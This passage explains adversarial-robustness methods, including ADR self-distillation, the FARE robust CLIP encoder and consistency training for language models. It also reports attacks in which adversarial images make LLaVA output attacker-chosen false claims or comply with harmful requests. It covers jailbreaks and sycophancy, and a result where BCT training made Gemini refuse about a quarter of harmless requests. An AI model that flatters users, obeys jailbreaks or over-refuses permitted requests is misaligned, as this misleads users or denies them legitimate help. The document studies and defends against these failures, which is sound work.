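The theory offers little assurance that the first network's answers are right. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network's predictions approach the true class probabilities, with an error of at most

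$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N_{\rho\varepsilon} K}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \Big(\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta + L\Big)\rho\varepsilon$$

In this formula, N is the number of training images, K the number of classes, N_ρε the number of boxes of size ρε needed to cover all the training images, κ a constant of at least 1, and δ the permitted chance of failure. L limits how fast the true probabilities change, and L_θ how fast the network's predictions change. CIFAR-10 images seldom match to within a few brightness levels at every pixel, so small boxes would each cover about one image and N_ρε would be close to N. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the first term is then at least 4.3, so the bound guarantees nothing, because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. Larger boxes reduce the first term but increase the second.

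### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

Self-distillation requires two rounds of adversarial training. Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), from Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, needs only one, because its teacher is a running average of the student's weights, with the same update rate as the one OA-AT uses for LPIPS. ADR builds the target for an image x with label y in three steps:

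1. Run the averaged copy on the clean image, divide its logits by a temperature τ, and apply the softmax. Call the result P.
2. Reduce the copy's share of the target if its top class is wrong. If p_top is the probability of its top class and p_y that of the label, the share is λ_x = λ − (p_top − p_y), or zero if this is negative.
3. Mix the copy's prediction with the one-hot label: t = λ_x P + (1 − λ_x) y.

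The attack maximises the cross-entropy with t, and the student then minimises it on the perturbed image. ADR can also replace the hard label in TRADES.

Both settings change during training, following a cosine curve. The copy's predictions are poor at the start, so τ starts high and λ starts low. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 over 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, τ falls from 1.5 to 1, and λ follows the same schedule as on CIFAR-10.

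Suppose that near the end of training on CIFAR-10, the copy's softened prediction for an image labelled "frog" is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for frog, deer and truck. The copy's share drops from 0.95 to 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, and the target is

$$0.65\times(0.3,\,0.6,\,0.1)+0.35\times(1,\,0,\,0)=(0.545,\,0.39,\,0.065)$$

so "frog" comes first again. This always works. If d is the gap between the copy's top class and the label, the label stays ahead as long as the copy's share is below 1/(1 + d). The rule sets the share to at most λ − d, which is lower because λ is less than 1.

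The copy learns from a student that already trains on softened targets, and the temperature softens the copy's predictions again. This repeated softening could make the student's predictions extremely uncertain. If the student matched its targets exactly on both clean and perturbed images, its probability for the correct class would settle at about 18% under the final CIFAR-10 settings. Without the one-hot label's share of the target, it would fall to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Training is unlikely to get that far, because τ and λ reach their final values only when the learning rate has dropped to a hundredth of its initial value. But Wu and colleagues found that ADR networks made less certain predictions than PGD-trained ones.

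They compared networks with and without ADR under AutoAttack at 8/255. These are the results for a ResNet-18:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.52% | 48.81% | 43.19% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with ADR | 82.41% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.95% | 50.10% | 48.17% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with ADR | 83.40% | 51.02% | 50.40% |
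| CIFAR-100, PGD | 55.81% | 24.95% | 19.66% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD with ADR | 56.10% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.37% | 24.71% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES with ADR | 56.54% | 26.42% | 25.15% |

ADR improved robust accuracy in every case and barely reduced clean accuracy. The gain over PGD training on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be chance, since robust accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without it over five runs, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues also varied the weight β in TRADES and found a better trade-off with ADR than without it, a comparison that OA-AT's ablation lacks. An epoch took 83 seconds with ADR and 81 seconds without it.

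ADR helps less when combined with other techniques. Using the averaged weights as the final network, without ADR's targets, already raises the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 to 49.93%, and adding AWP raises it to 50.72%. ADR adds 0.46 points to this combination on the ResNet-18 and 0.25 on a WideResNet-34-10. When TRADES is combined with weight averaging and AWP, adding ADR lowers robust accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. On CIFAR-100, ADR adds about one point in each of these comparisons.

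Wu and colleagues report 28.50% for ADR on CIFAR-100 and 26.70% for RSLAD, which uses a separate teacher. This comparison overstates ADR's advantage because its figure includes weight averaging and AWP. ADR alone scored 26.87%, roughly the same as RSLAD, without needing a robust teacher.

ADR reduces robust overfitting but doesn't remove it. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy still falls by 3.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 5.6 without ADR. The teacher may be part of the reason, since *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that averaged weights also lose robust accuracy as training continues after the learning rate drops. A teacher that is trained first and then fixed, as in the self-distillation of Dong and colleagues, can't deteriorate in this way.

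Wu and colleagues build on the label-noise account, but ADR addresses only part of the problem it describes. The averaged copy receives the clean image, so every perturbed image in the box again gets the same target. They justify this by observing that a robust network's predictions change little under attack, but that doesn't show what the right predictions are.

### A frozen image encoder

The network CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and sentences into vectors called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the classes, by comparing an image's embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a frog" and picking the closest. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which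 answer questions about images, pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

An attack on the encoder therefore affects every system built on it. An earlier defence, TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder with PGD training on ImageNet, using the dataset's class names as the possible captions. This may distort the encoder's embeddings of images that don't belong to any ImageNet class. TeCoA's loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so it treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) as equal, even though a language model would receive numbers twice as large from the second.

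Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replace the label with the original encoder's output. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy φ_org and trains the encoder to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. If the original embedding is (3, 4) and the new one is (6, 8), the direction is the same but the length has doubled. FARE's loss is 3² + 4² = 25, so it penalises this change in length, which TeCoA ignores.

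FARE needs no labels, captions or text encoder because the frozen image encoder computes the target from the image alone, so it can train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet, without its labels, to compare FARE fairly with TeCoA. Two epochs were enough, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

Since the clean image is also in the box, a low loss keeps its embedding close to the original too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the image and any caption then changes by at most

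$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

If the original embedding has length 5 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.2. A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

They tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, attacking 500 images from each. The scores below average question-answering accuracy with CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption matches human ones, so they aren't percentages:

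| Encoder | Training bound | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE scores nearly ten points higher than TeCoA on clean images and a few points higher under attack. Even the most robust version still loses more than half its score under attacks at 4/255.

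Protection was much better against an attacker who wants one exact output, such as a false claim about vaccines or a link to a harmful site. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per attempt. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, it never did. An attack with 500 steps succeeded much less often, so using it would have made the encoders look safer than they are.

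Robust encoders also made LLaVA less vulnerable to images designed to make it comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. With attack images at 16/255, it complied with 24 and 15, and at 64/255 with 36 and 23. TeCoA did about as well as FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. FARE also doesn't defend the text input.

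### Language models and consistency training

Similarly, an irrelevant change to a prompt can change a language model's answer. The model may agree with a wrong belief because the user mentions it (sycophancy), or comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse because someone embeds it in misleading text (a jailbreak). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the model's behaviour on the plain prompt as the target for the altered one.

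They compare two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which earlier researchers had introduced, generates the model's answer to each plain prompt before training starts. It then fine-tunes the model for one epoch to produce that answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches internal activations instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\;\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{altered}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\mathrm{plain}})\big\|^2$$

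where h is the activation at layer l and text position t, θ₀ are the model's original weights, and the average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share. This is nearly the same loss as FARE's. The main difference is that nobody searches for the worst alteration during training. The altered prompts come from a prepared set, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense, and the results depend on how well that set represents later attacks.

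For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model resisted it. They used unaltered questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to check for lost ability. For jailbreaks, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model still answered harmless requests that only look harmful. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading model at the time. They trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks:

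| Training | Resists wrong suggestions | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Answers from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in this test, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. This is unsurprising, because the training set contained only cases where the model had refused the plain prompt, so every target was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts to the training data would fix this, but did not test it. The test had only 105 harmless requests of this kind, so the 73.1% answer rate is uncertain by about nine points either way.

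Sycophancy fell much more in the smaller open models. Gemma 2 27B resisted 70.4% of wrong suggestions before training, 80.0% after BCT and 82.4% after ACT.

A model's own answers are a safe choice of target but not always the best one, as the last row of the table shows. In the sycophancy test, the answers came instead from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, and MMLU accuracy fell by 24 points. In the jailbreak test, they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. The trained model then answered more harmless requests than after BCT, but more jailbreaks also succeeded.

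### Errors in the copy's answers

All these methods turn the copy's mistakes into targets. The most direct example is FARE, which trains the new encoder to keep a picture near the wrong caption if the original CLIP placed it there, even under attack. On clean ImageNet images, CLIP is 74.9% accurate and FARE trained at 2/255 is 74.2% accurate. TeCoA reaches 80.2% because it learns from the labels. FARE can also add errors on images unlike those it trained on. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%.

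Consistency training has the same limitation. If the model answers a plain question wrongly, training teaches it to repeat the wrong answer when the user suggests something else. Irpan and colleagues point out that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the original model behaved safely. Selecting those prompts requires a standard from outside the model, such as a filter designed by people.

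ADR also uses the dataset's labels, which don't depend on the network and keep the original class first in the target. But in the frog example, the student still learns a probability of 0.39 for "deer", whether the picture really contains a deer or the copy is mistaken. A frozen copy would keep repeating the same mistake. ADR's copy is an average of the student's weights, so whatever the student learns from a bad target also shifts the next one, and only the label's share of the target counteracts that shift.
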